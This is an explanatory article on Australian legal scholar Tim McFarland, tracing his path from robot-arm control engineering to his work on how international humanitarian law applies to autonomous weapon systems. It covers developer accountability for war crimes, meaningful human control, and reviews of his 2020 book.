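# Tim McFarland: from engineering to the law of autonomous weapons

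## Who is Tim McFarland, and what did he do before he turned to law?

Tim McFarland (born 1971) is an Australian legal scholar who writes about the law of armed conflict, especially weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. His best-known work is the 2020 book *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, which grew out of his doctorate at Melbourne Law School. His latest known post is as a Research Fellow at the University of Queensland's law school. He began his career as a mechanical engineer, and his earliest listed publications, from 1995, are about controlling a robot arm.

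### The law he works on

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. It applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. A separate body of law, the *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force at all. The core treaties of IHL are the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements them, is the main text on the conduct of attacks and the standard McFarland usually applies. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

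Simon McKenzie interviewed McFarland for *Autonomy in Weapons and the Law*, an episode of the podcast Law and the Future of War. They discussed legal principles including distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means that an attacker may target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No formula exists for weighing the harm against the advantage, so somebody has to make a judgement. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive.

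An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. For example, a drone might circle over an area for some hours and dive on any radar it detects. Under the rule of distinction, the radar must belong to an air-defence battery and not to a civilian airport. Proportionality depends on what is next to the radar at the moment of impact, which might be a block of flats. The duty to take precautions is also difficult to meet, because the officer who launched the drone may be unable to call it back. All three duties fall on people, who made their decision hours earlier without knowing which radar the drone would hit. Much of the legal argument about AWS is about whether a decision made that early, with so little information, can satisfy the rules.

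Lawyers also separate weapons law from targeting law, and McFarland's book has a chapter on each. Weapons law covers which weapons are unlawful in themselves, such as those that cannot be directed at a specific military target. Targeting law covers how a force may use a lawful weapon, and against what. A rifle is lawful under weapons law, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it still breaks targeting law. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon must check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, which is known as an Article 36 review.

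Many opponents of AWS and a good number of governments have also asked for "meaningful human control". They want people to keep real control over weapons and attacks, but they disagree about what counts as real, and the phrase has no settled definition. On a strict reading, a person must approve every attack, which would rule out the radar drone. A looser reading would allow the drone if a person understood how it behaves and set tight limits on its area, flying time and kind of target.

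States have debated autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. McFarland (2021) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and The Jus Ad Bellum* that the debate had lasted about seven years, and five more have passed since. The latest round ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block an agreement because they decide by consensus. ABC News (2026) described the result in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* as a softened deal to keep talking for two years.

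The parties disagreed over individual words. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept "negotiate" or any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", so the parties settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force is still undecided. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the wire reports agree on the outcome. For now, no treaty deals specifically with AWS, so their regulation relies on the general rules of IHL.

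### Two papers on a robot arm

None of McFarland's published biographies gives a date for his degree in mechanical engineering. The earliest dated event in his career is from June 1995, when he and Simon D. Hill presented "A comparison of fuzzy and computed-torque control of a robot arm" at a conference in Melbourne on industrial uses of artificial intelligence. "A comparison of fuzzy and gain-scheduling control of a robot arm" followed a month later, also in Melbourne, at the national conference of the Australian Robot Association. The University of Queensland includes both papers in its list of his works.

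All three methods named in those titles work inside the same feedback loop. A sensor measures the angle of a joint, and usually its speed. A computer subtracts the measured angle from the target angle to get the error, then uses the error to compute a torque, or turning force. The motor applies the torque, the joint moves a little, and the sensor measures again, often hundreds of times a second. The hardware and software that run the loop make up a control system, which directs the machine in place of a human operator.

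The methods differ in the middle step, from error to torque. Take one link of an arm, hinged at a motorised joint like a forearm at an elbow. At 0° it hangs straight down and at 90° it is level. Gravity pulls it downwards with a torque of 5 newton-metres when it is level and 4.7 when it is at 70°. The link is at rest at 70° and has to reach 90° and stay there. (These numbers, and all those that follow, are purely illustrative; none comes from McFarland and Hill.)

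The crudest controller multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain. With a gain of 0.5 newton-metres per degree, the error of 20° produces 10 newton-metres, and the link rises. But the push shrinks as the error does. Near 80° the motor supplies only about 5 newton-metres, gravity cancels it, and the link comes to rest ten degrees short. A higher gain narrows the shortfall and makes the link more likely to overshoot and swing. (Industrial controllers commonly add a term that accumulates the error over time, which cures the shortfall but can itself cause overshoot.)

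Computed-torque control attacks the problem with physics. The designer writes down the equation of motion of the arm and stores it in the controller. At each pass the controller computes a suitable acceleration from the error and the speed, and then uses the equation to find the torque that will produce it. For the single link, leaving friction aside, the rule could be:

torque = inertia × (25 × error − 10 × speed) + gravity torque at the present angle

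Suppose the inertia is 0.2 kilogram square metres. At 70° the error is 20°, or 0.35 radians, and the speed is zero, so the bracket comes to 8.7 radians per second squared. Multiplying by the inertia gives 1.7 newton-metres. The gravity term adds 4.7, so the motor delivers 6.4. By 80° the link is rising at about 31° a second. The speed term outweighs the error term, so the total drops to 4.7 newton-metres, slightly less than gravity at that angle, and the link slows down. At 90° only the gravity term remains, so the motor supplies exactly 5 newton-metres and the link stays still.

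It works because the equation is right. If a small tool is added to the end of the link, the torque from gravity rises from 5 to 5.5 newton-metres, and unless the equation is updated, the link settles nearly 6° too low. In a real arm the equation is also much longer, because each joint's movement disturbs the others and the load on the shoulder depends on how far the elbow is bent.

Gain scheduling uses less physics at each pass. It starts with linearisation, which treats a curved relationship as a straight line close to one working point. The lecture notes in the University of Auckland's *Fuzzy Control* describe gain scheduling as the obvious next step: the designer repeats the calculation for several working points, and the controller uses the result for the region the link is in. If the designer divides the link's range at 30° and 60°, the controller might store a holding torque of 4.8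 newton-metres for the top region, about right for 75°, and a gain of 0.1 per degree. For the bottom region it might store a holding torque of 1.3 and another gain. At 70°, which is 20° short of a 90° target, the controller uses the top region's values, and the motor delivers 4.8 plus 0.1 times 20, or 6.8 newton-metres, less a braking term once the link is moving. The link stops about 2° short because the stored holding torque is slightly too low for 90°. More regions would shrink that error, but the designer would have to tune each one, and the torque can jump as the link crosses between regions.

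Fuzzy control doesn't need the equation of motion. The designer writes rules in words, as an experienced operator might, such as "if the error is large and the link is still, supply 8 newton-metres" and "if the error is medium and the link is still, supply 6." The method is called fuzzy because an error can be partly medium and partly large. If an error is fully medium at 15° and shifts steadily to fully large at 35°, then an error of 20° is 0.75 medium and 0.25 large. The controller applies both rules in those proportions, 0.75 × 6 plus 0.25 × 8, and the motor delivers 6.5 newton-metres. Other rules take over as the link moves. One might cut the torque to 4 when the error is small and the link is rising fast, and another might hold it at 5 when the error is zero and the link is still.

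So the fuzzy controller arrives at almost the same push as the computed-torque controller, 6.5 against 6.4, but only because the illustrative rules happen to contain good numbers. The designer of a computed-torque controller puts knowledge of gravity into an equation, while the designer of a fuzzy controller puts it into the rules by experience or trial and error. Fuzzy logic can also be added to a conventional controller. Ha and Negnevitsky (1996), in *Fuzzy Tuning In Motion Control*, used it to keep adjusting such a controller's settings according to the error and its rate of change. It is unclear from McFarland and Hill's titles whether their fuzzy logic was the controller itself or an addition to a conventional one.

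Their results are not on the public record either. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the June paper as seven pages long in its contents list, *8. IEA/AIE 1995*, but the catalogue entries for the two papers include no abstracts and do not show whether the fuzzy controller performed better. The comparisons were probably about how much a good model of the arm helps, since that is where the methods differ. Hill had two other papers at the June conference, one of them on a design system for fuzzy controllers, so the interest in fuzzy methods may have been at least as much Hill's as McFarland's.

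### From computing to law

The Queensland list has no entries between July 1995 and 2014, when McFarland reappears as a co-author on the law of war crimes. Most of his first career probably falls in those nineteen years. *Tim McFarland*, a short biography on Cambridge University Press's blog Fifteen Eighty Four, lists the stages in order: a degree in mechanical engineering, "a varied information technology career", a JD (a law degree for people who already hold a degree in another subject), and the doctorate. The biography gives no dates and doesn't name his employers in computing or the university that awarded the JD.

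McFarland also has a degree in economics, listed in the University of Queensland's *Dr Tim McFarland* and in *Tim McFarland*, a contributor's biography at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Neither shows whether he took it before, after or alongside his engineering degree. He has worked in the IHL department of the Australian Red Cross as well. National Red Cross societies have a recognised role in spreading knowledge of IHL, to armed forces and governments among others, so the job would have been close to his later subject. His biographies omit what he did there and whether it was before, during or after his doctorate.

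McFarland's public profiles give no reason for his change of field. His work on a robot arm may have led to his interest in autonomous weapons, and the third chapter of his book opens with the technology of autonomous machines, including control systems. But he spent years in information technology in between, and could have come to the law of war another way. In the next available record, he is a PhD candidate at the Asia Pacific Centre for Military Law in Melbourne, on a research team that an earlier ICRC biography links to a project on emerging technologies of warfare.

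## What did he argue during his doctorate at Melbourne?

McFarland completed his doctorate at Melbourne Law School in 2017 with a thesis called *The Status of Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian Law*. He had already published two articles on the subject. In the first, he and his supervisor Tim McCormack asked whether people who develop autonomous weapons could be guilty of war crimes. In the second, he explained what lawyers need to understand about these weapons. He later reused parts of both articles in his book.

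### The project and his supervisors

The Australian Research Council, a government body that funds university research, paid for the Asia Pacific Centre for Military Law's technology project. In the front matter of his book, McFarland acknowledges a grant from the council's Discovery Projects scheme.

McCormack is a professor of IHL who has advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) and has held a post at the University of Tasmania. McFarland credits him with helping identify and refine the issues in their joint article. Rain Liivoja, the other supervisor, was a senior lecturer at Melbourne Law School. He and McFarland later worked together at the University of Queensland, where Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues wrote a short outline of the law on AWS. In his acknowledgements, McFarland thanks both supervisors and a third academic, Robert Mathews, for their support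 with the thesis and the book. Liivoja's influence on the argument is harder to trace than McCormack's because McFarland thanks him only in general terms.

### Can a developer commit a war crime?

In *Mind the Gap*, McFarland and McCormack (2014) concentrated on the accountability of developers for serious violations committed with AWS. By 2014 the argument about accountability had two extremes. Some people thought nobody would answer for such violations and wanted a complete ban, while others thought the weapons raised no new problem and existing law could adapt. The US Naval War College's journal, International Law Studies, published the article in *Volume 90 (2014)*, beside one by Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman on adapting the law to AWS.

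Developers matter because they gain influence over attacks. A rifle manufacturer determines how far and how accurately its rifles shoot, but not whom a soldier shoots. The developers of an AWS write or train the software that distinguishes a tank from a bus, and they may set the confidence level it must reach before the weapon fires. The officer who launches the weapon still chooses the place and time. But McFarland and McCormack pointed out that a highly autonomous weapon can take over some or all of the work that combat personnel used to do. It then becomes harder to hold those personnel or their commanders accountable for a crime. Part of the control has passed to developers, who may never go near a battlefield and whose choices take effect in every copy of the weapon.

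Ahern (2015), in *International criminal law and autonomous weapons*, called prosecuting the programmer intuitive but "overly simplistic". A prosecutor needs a mode of responsibility, meaning a legally recognised way of being party to a crime, and McFarland and McCormack outlined the modes most likely to apply to developers. The legal blog Rethinking SLIC, which draws on their article, reviews the possible modes in the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the ICC.

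Perpetration covers people who commit a crime themselves, carry out a common plan with others, or use another person to commit the crime. In each case the ICC looks for control over the crime. A programmer has some control over what the weapon does, but usually none over where an army sends it.

Aiding and abetting, which covers people who give practical help, seems to suit developers better because their job is to supply the means. But the Rome Statute requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a prosecutor could rarely show that a software company wanted civilians to be killed.

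Command responsibility has a lower mental threshold, because commanders are liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes that they knew or should have known about. However, they must have effective control over the forces that commit the crimes, and programmers normally don't command anyone.

Rethinking SLIC also raises a more general objection, that a machine can't form an intention and so can't commit the underlying crime to which a human would be an accomplice. This objection is weaker than it looks, because courts don't ask whether a rifle had criminal intent. If an AWS is also a tool, the court can ask directly whether the person who used it had the necessary state of mind.

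The first of two remaining obstacles is timing. A war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, but developers often finish their work in peacetime. Peretko (2015), in *The Act of Killing*, cites McFarland and McCormack on this point and adds that the people who procured the weapon may escape responsibility for the same reason. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds the same gap and considers whether other international crimes could fill it. Genocide and crimes against humanity can occur in peacetime, and the crime of aggression extends to planning and preparation. But their thresholds are so high that Lubin thinks they are unlikely to cover most preparations for war.

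The other obstacle is the developer's state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A person must mean to bring about the consequence, or be aware that it will follow "in the ordinary course of events". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019) explains that the ICC's judges, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, held that such awareness means "virtual certainty". Recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk, isn't enough.

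### A programmer's mistake

Lubin imagines a drone fleet, Emberstrike, that makes a useful test case. Its engineers train it in peacetime on records of fighting in open countryside. An army then sends it over a crowded city, where it flags ordinary activities, such as repairing rooftop antennas, as suspicious. In Lubin's version, human operators have to authorise the strikes, and the number of alerts overwhelms them. Suppose instead that Emberstrike attacks without approval and kills two people mending an antenna. Is the programmer who chose the training data guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians?

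According to McDougall's account of that crime, a prosecutor must prove that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilians, and that the accused intended this. The attack must also have taken place in the context of an armed conflict, and the accused must have known the facts that established the conflict. The two victims were civilians who died in a war, but the programmer did the work before the war, when those facts did not yet exist. Even if the judges overlooked the timing, the case would fail because the programmer meant Emberstrike to attack combatants, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the required state of mind.

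The answer is less clear if the programmer knew more. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that tests had shown the software mistaking 2% of civilians for combatants, and the programmer kept quiet. The risk to any one civilian is small, and taking it looks like recklessness, which Article 30 excludes. But if the fleet examines 200 civilians and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 1.8%. The programmer could have been 98% sure that the fleet would mark at least one civilian for attack, without knowing which one.

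It is hard to say whether a court would accept that as virtual certainty. McDougall discusses an operator who knows that a weapon can't reliably identify who is taking part in the fighting, but still deploys it among many civilians. A prosecutor would have a good chance of convicting that operator of wilful killing, or of murder if the conflict were a civil war. The programmer would have a better defence than the operator, because the programmer chose neither the city nor the number of flights.

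If the army learned of the error and kept using Emberstrike, McDougall would expect whoever made that decision to be liable. The gap is therefore widest for the first deaths, before anyone in the army knows about the error.

On a strict reading of the timing rule, a programmer who deliberately wrote software to kill civilians but finished it in peacetime would escape conviction for a war crime, though perhaps not for murder under national law. That is a reason to doubt the strict reading. Help with a crime usually comes before the crime, and it would be strange to excuse a helper because the war had not yet begun. Software also needs updates, and an engineer who patches a targeting system during a war is no longer working in peacetime. The intent requirement is therefore the stronger of the two obstacles to conviction that McFarland and McCormack identify.

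### Does the gap matter?

In April 2015 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Mind the Gap*, a report with the same main title as McFarland and McCormack's article. It covers civil as well as criminal liability, and describes existing mechanisms as "ill suited and inadequate" for the unlawful harm that fully autonomous weapons might cause. McFarland and McCormack had described significant obstacles to convicting developers, but Human Rights Watch found no plausible way to close the gap for anyone, as Scherer (2016) recounts, and so called for a complete ban.

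McDougall thinks this reasoning is backwards. Whether a weapon should be lawful is a question for IHL, and states can amend international criminal law if they want to close the gap. That is a good reply to the argument for a ban, because a gap that states can close is a poor reason to prohibit the weapon. But states still have to close it, and the slow progress in Geneva gives little reason to expect that soon.

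In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) accepts that the gap exists but denies that criminal law should fill it. An AWS might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that nobody can or should be criminally liable in that case, because criminal liability is about moral wrongdoing. Crootof instead proposes making the state that used the weapon responsible for the damage. This is modelled on tort, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they have caused.

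This is the better answer for honest mistakes. The families of the people on the roof could receive compensation without proof of what a programmer knew years before. It is less useful for dealing with the programmer who hid the test results. Crootof treats recklessness as sufficient for criminal liability, and McDougall notes that the international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda recognised it too. The Rome Statute does not recognise recklessness, so the size of the gap depends partly on which court hears the case.

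More recent writers have focused on that difference. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the ICC's narrow mental threshold as increasingly out of step with autonomous operations, and the problem is worse because even developers often can't fully explain an AI system's output. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had compared the mistakes of AWS with those of human soldiers and argued that AWS would target more accurately. Heller's comparison is awkward for anyone who treats the gap as new, because a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter generally isn't a war criminal either. AWS add distance, since the person whose error caused the death may be an engineer who never saw the target.

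Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting command responsibility and accessory liability to cover such cases. Even so, experience with civilian machines suggests that prosecutors may be slow to pursue developers. Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, notes that criminal investigations into Uber over a fatal crash involving one of its self-driving cars ended in March 2019. Bo sees this as typical of a tendency to hold users of autonomous vehicles responsible rather than their programmers.

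### What makes a machine autonomous?

McFarland wrote the second article alone, and it draws much more on his engineering background. *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* explains which features of autonomous machines matter for the law, and why. It is in the 2015 volume of the International Review of the Red Cross, and Cambridge University Press put it online in March 2016.

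Control engineers divide a system into the plant, which does the physical work, and the controller, which directs it. In McFarland's 1995 papers the plant was a robot arm. In a gun turret it is the gun and its mounting. A gunner who aims by hand is the controller. Software can take over that role by signalling an electric motor to pivot the turret, and the gun may be the same in both cases. Autonomy is a change in the controller, and therefore in how much of the job the gunner still does.

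For McFarland, autonomy describes a relationship between people and a machine more than a type of machine. He treats it as a continuum that varies with the function and the circumstances. A drone might fly itself but leave every choice of target to a person, then choose targets itself if it lost its radio link. A single autonomy score for the whole drone would hide these differences. Engineers have still devised scales that assign such scores, and McFarland cites several, including one from NASA. He also notes that technical experts disagree about how to define autonomy. Some measure it by how long an operator can leave the machine alone, and others by the machine's capacity to govern itself within limits set in its program.

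McFarland rejects the distinction lawyers often draw between "automated" machines, which follow fixed rules, and "autonomous" ones, which choose for themselves, because in both cases a computer is running a program. When he writes that a machine decides something, he means only that the computer starts the action according to its programming, without a command from the operator. If the law depended on the label, a government could keep its weapon out of the debate by calling it automated, even if it did the same job as a weapon that others called autonomous.

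This view is hardest to defend for machine learning. McFarland acknowledges that training is error-prone, because real situations always differ from the examples used in training. Emberstrike fails in this way. Nobody wrote a rule telling the fleet to fire at people on rooftops, so a court learns little about what the programmers chose from the fact that the fleet acts according to its programming. McFarland's description still keeps attention on the people who picked the examples and tested the result, whereas a court that said the machine had made the choice would have nobody to question.

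McFarland cites a wide range of military projects, including a US Navy programme for cargo aircraft that fly themselves and Hydra, a proposed underwater mothership for launching drones. He also discusses networks in which many such machines would work with each other and with people. In a network, the machine that finds the target may not be the one that fires, which makes it harder to establish who or what made the decision.

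Much of this has little legal importance. McFarland argues that the systems that raise legal challenges are those programmed to make decisions the law regulates. A turret that picks its own target always makes such a decision, while a cargo helicopter that picks its own landing place seldom does. With the turret, control and responsibility shift from the people lawyers have traditionally seen as the decision-makers to those who develop and deploy the system. *Mind the Gap* had already described this shift for developers. The article reaches it from the engineering side and extends it to the people who put the weapon into service.

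McFarland therefore advised lawyers to work from a realistic picture of the technology and look past the label to the particular function that the software has taken over. They should then ask what duties people have, because machines are not subjects of IHL, and he thought it very unlikely that they ever would be. He also suggested that there may be limits to how well the rules of IHL can govern the changed relationship between soldiers and their weapons.

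In the second half of 2015 McFarland and Liivoja spoke to Farrago, the University of Melbourne's student magazine. *The DIY Killer Robot* quotes McFarland as saying, "I think regulating this field will be extremely difficult." He reasoned that many of the parts in an autonomous weapon are also used in ordinary computers. A government can track guns more easily than the software and chips that would aim them. Liivoja doubted that any ban would work, and mentioned a YouTube video of a man fitting a submachine gun to a drone. Both men thought the technology at the time was much more primitive than the media suggested.

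McFarland told the magazine that criminal law assumes a perpetrator who "selects a target and pulls a trigger". He and Liivoja hoped that legal responsibility would shift from the operator to the programmers and engineers. Liivoja expected product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for defects, to become more relevant to the armed forces. Product liability is closer to Crootof's torts than to a war crimes trial, and it avoids the question of intent, which McFarland and McCormack had found so difficult.

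## What did he conclude about human control and existing law?

McFarland's next works put him at odds with campaigners for a ban. In 2018 he argued that people still control an AWS because people write the software that runs it. In his 2020 book he concluded that existing IHL does not prohibit such weapons outright, though it limits how armed forces may use them. The ICRC agrees with much of this but thinks states urgently need new rules.

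### Canberra and Jai Galliott

By 2018 McFarland was a Research Fellow at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra, on the campus of the Australian Defence Force Academy. According to his ICRC biography, he was in the Values in Defence & Security Technology group, part of the School of Engineering and Information Technology. He worked on the social, legal and ethical aspects of new military technology. His biographies don't give exact dates for the post. The book's front matter still lists UNSW as his employer, but the blog International Law Reporter listed him at Queensland when it announced the book on 8 July 2020.

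In the acknowledgements, McFarland thanks the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research for a grant, with the usual disclaimer that his opinions aren't necessarily the Air Force's. The award number suggests that the grant dates from 2018, and by then he had already published the account of autonomy on which much of the book rests. The timing is relevant because some readers may wonder about the money, since the United States opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons and the book finds no general ban in existing law.

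Jai Galliott, an Australian ethicist of military technology, led the group. He had written about whether it is fair to fight by drone against an enemy who can't hit back, and about robots, strategy and the prospects for peace. In 2016 McFarland reviewed Galliott's book *Military Robots: Mapping the Moral Landscape* for an engineering magazine. The same year they published a two-part survey of autonomous military systems. McFarland was first author of the part on law, and Galliott of the part on ethics.

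The University of Queensland lists two later chapters, both in volumes that Galliott co-edited. "The big data paradox and its importance to strategy and military systems development" (2020), written with Massimiliano Cappuccio, is in a book on big data and democracy. "Understanding AI and autonomy" (2021) is closer to McFarland's main subject. According to its subtitle, it problematises "the meaningful human control argument against killer robots". McFarland had already questioned common ideas about such control in 2018, writing alone.

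### Is autonomous control still human control?

In March 2018 the ICRC and two academic programmes held a roundtable in Melbourne on new military technology in urban warfare. The roundtable led to McFarland's post "Autonomous weapons and human control" on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which publishes outside authors without adopting their views.

McFarland starts from the fact that people wrote the program that the weapon's control system runs. The program need not copy the way a soldier would reason, and it may even tell the machine how to learn, but people still defined the process. Unless something malfunctions, everything the weapon does follows from that process. He concludes that the control system is one of the means by which people control the weapon, and doesn't take it away from its operators, even if nobody is in a position to intervene.

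In the second step, McFarland considers the choice between an AWS and an ordinary weapon. He thinks humans make the decisions in both cases and that the main difference is when they make them, though many people describe it as a choice between a human decision and a machine's. A gunner decides during the attack, whereas with an AWS, somebody defined the decision process earlier and encoded it in software, which the computer then executes.

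The operator's decision may also become broader. An officer could send the radar drone from the earlier example against one particular radar, much as they would fire an ordinary missile. Or the officer could decide that the drone may attack any air-defence radar in a valley that afternoon, and let the software choose the individual targets. McFarland calls decisions of this broader kind "policy-like".

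On this view, the attacker's legal duties remain. An AWS may be enough to fulfil them in some circumstances, while in others they may require a great deal of direct human involvement. McFarland therefore defines meaningful human control by its result, as the use of whatever human or technical measures will keep an operation within the commander's intent, the law and ethical limits. Depending on the operation, a person might have to approve each attack, supervise with the power to stop it, or do neither.

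This is a good account of who is answerable for an attack, but it is less helpful on how much control is enough. If a child steps on a landmine ten years after somebody buried it, the explosion carries out a human decision, because people designed the fuse and placed the mine. Few people would call that adequate control. McFarland could agree, because the mine has not kept the operation within the law. But then whether control is adequate depends on the legal limits, and it hardly matters that people designed the mechanism.

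Readers of the post pressed him on machines that learn, and one could not see how programmers could control what a weapon learned after they had finished with it. McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict what it could learn, and test the learning software like any other program, so that its behaviour stayed within legal and ethical limits. He admitted it was still unclear whether developers would have to anticipate every change in behaviour or only keep the changes within bounds, and whether lawyers would have to review the weapon again after each significant change. He agreed that the answers could change the debate, and later took up the question of repeated reviews at Queensland.

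Another reader asked what was "meaningful" about control that works only in a limited range of situations and when everything goes to plan. McFarland answered that the test should be the combined effect of all the controls on a weapon, including code and live commands. The reader also asked about neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain and might let a machine learn by doing. McFarland doubted that they would fundamentally affect the debate, because armed forces could use them only within existing legal and ethical constraints.

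In a third comment, the reader asked whether a programmer's choice of software architecture corresponds to a judgement that a particular object is a military objective. In the radar example, the programmer decided that a certain signal indicates an air-defence radar, but nobody decided that attacking this radar, next to this block of flats, was worth the likely deaths. McFarland's argument suggests that the officer made that decision by launching the drone, and should not have launched it without knowing enough to decide. That is convincing for an empty stretch of coast, but the officer would rarely know enough over a city.

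McFarland also separated control from other reasons for keeping people involved. Some critics argue that the public conscience would not permit highly autonomous weapons, or that attacks by such weapons erode the dignity of the people they strike. Others fear that governments will go to war more readily if their own soldiers are not in danger. If these arguments are persuasive, he wrote, it may be worth recognising a minimum level of human involvement as a separate requirement. He objected only to treating it as a question of control. This is a substantial concession, because it means that an AWS could comply with every targeting rule and still be unacceptable for reasons that better software would not fix.

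### What the 2020 book covers

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* deals only with international humanitarian law. In the introduction, McFarland acknowledges that the debate also involves military effectiveness, strategy, ethics and politics, and cites Galliott on all four. He discusses autonomy in general instead of one weapon because nobody yet knew exactly what future systems would look like. He applies the rules for wars between states, and covers autonomy in selecting and attacking targets but not in navigation alone.

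He also assumes that the gun or missile itself is lawful. An autonomous chemical weapon, for example, is unlawful because it is a chemical weapon, whether or not it is autonomous. The assumption lets him isolate the legal effect of the control system, but it leaves some real weapons for separate study, such as anti-personnel mines, which already have special rules that may interact with autonomy.

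He works from the *lex lata*, the law as it stands, and leaves aside the many proposals for what it should become. He relies mainly on Additional Protocol I, which had 174 parties when he wrote. Lawyers disagree about which of its rules also bind states that are not parties, as customary law. Where a rule's meaning is disputed, he tries to use the most commonly accepted interpretation, to keep the argument on the technology.

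McFarland says he is neither for nor against developing AWS. He recognises why states want them, including safety for their own soldiers and lower costs, but considers IHL too narrow a basis for deciding whether to build them. His neutrality is genuine but limited, because asking only whether current law forbids a weapon will probably lead to a more permissive answer than asking whether the law is good enough.

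### Does existing law forbid these weapons?

The chapter on weapons law deals with three general rules. One prohibits indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that can't be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. For an ordinary missile, the test mostly concerns guidance and blast, but for an AWS it must also cover the software that selects the target. A drone that attacks radars would be unlawful everywhere if it could never distinguish military radars from civilian ones. If it could distinguish them reliably at sea but not near an airport, it would pass this test, and targeting law would govern where a commander could use it.

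Another rule forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It takes up only about a page of the book, which is reasonable because it concerns what a weapon does to the human body. A bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a computer aims it.

McFarland spends about eleven pages on the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and appears in an updated form in Additional Protocol I. Under the clause, people in cases that treaties don't cover are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Opponents of AWS rely on it because no treaty deals specifically with these weapons. It also gives legal form to the worries about dignity and conscience that McFarland had treated separately in 2018. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules. Even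 if it can outlaw a weapon, somebody would have to establish what the dictates of public conscience are, which is difficult while states are so divided.

Targeting law then governs each use of a lawful AWS. McFarland's chapter on it has two parts, on human involvement and on targeting processes. The processes matter because an attack usually comes after staff have chosen objectives, checked intelligence, estimated civilian harm and picked a suitable weapon. Even if software selects the final target, people may have done most of that work. But their work may be out of date by the time the weapon fires, and the duty to cancel an attack when circumstances change doesn't end at launch.

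McFarland's main conclusion is that IHL "presents no impenetrable barriers" to the continued development and use of AWS. States must still follow the same rules as for any other weapon, so some designs will be unlawful, and even a lawful design cannot lawfully be used in every situation. But his conclusion rules out the view that autonomy is unlawful in itself, whether under the Martens Clause or any other general rule.

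### What the reviewers said

In a review of the book, Courtney Westphal praised it for making clear what it covers and assumes. Westphal thought it worked best read as a whole but also suited readers consulting single chapters. The review called the case study in the accountability chapter "appropriately abstract" and accepted McFarland's claim to neutrality.

Moiz Khan, a research assistant at a security think tank in Islamabad, was more critical. In *Tim Mcfarland, Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Khan admired the book's clear legal analysis and grasp of technology, but wanted more views from the armed forces, governments and campaign groups. Khan also complained that the book covers only IHL, which was McFarland's stated choice, and offers too little practical guidance. This last complaint seems inconsistent with Khan's praise for the book's "pragmatic and feasible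 resolutions".

The two reviews leave some doubt about what McFarland recommended. His final chapter is about five pages long and covers how to define and regulate AWS. According to Khan, it calls for a moratorium on developing and using AWS until suitable law is in place, perhaps through a new treaty or codes of conduct, along with technical measures such as human oversight and self-destruct mechanisms. That is hard to reconcile with McFarland's statement in the introduction that the book doesn't attempt to prescribe a path of development. Khan also says McFarland distinguishes autonomous weapons from automated ones, but McFarland had rejected that distinction in the article that supplied much of his third chapter. These discrepancies make it safer to treat the moratorium as Khan's reading than as McFarland's position.

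### The Red Cross's case for new rules

The fullest recent argument for changing the law is the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026 with an executive summary. Yet it starts from a view close to McFarland's, that existing law already applies to AWS and that the decision to carry out an attack "is always made by a human". It leaves the Martens Clause and ethics aside, so its case rests mostly on the ordinary rules of weapons law and targeting law.

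The disagreement is about how much a person can decide in advance. Lawyers are divided on whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon or only when the weapon picks a target. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because people can't make the necessary judgements after that. On this view, the commander must be satisfied before activation that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.

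This test is demanding. Suppose the radar drone searches 400 square kilometres for six hours and could encounter 20 radars, some of them on civilian ships and airfields. The officer would have to consider all 20, including any that might move next to a hospital during the flight. If the drone searches ten square kilometres for 20 minutes, it may encounter only two. Tight limits on area and time make the legal judgement possible.

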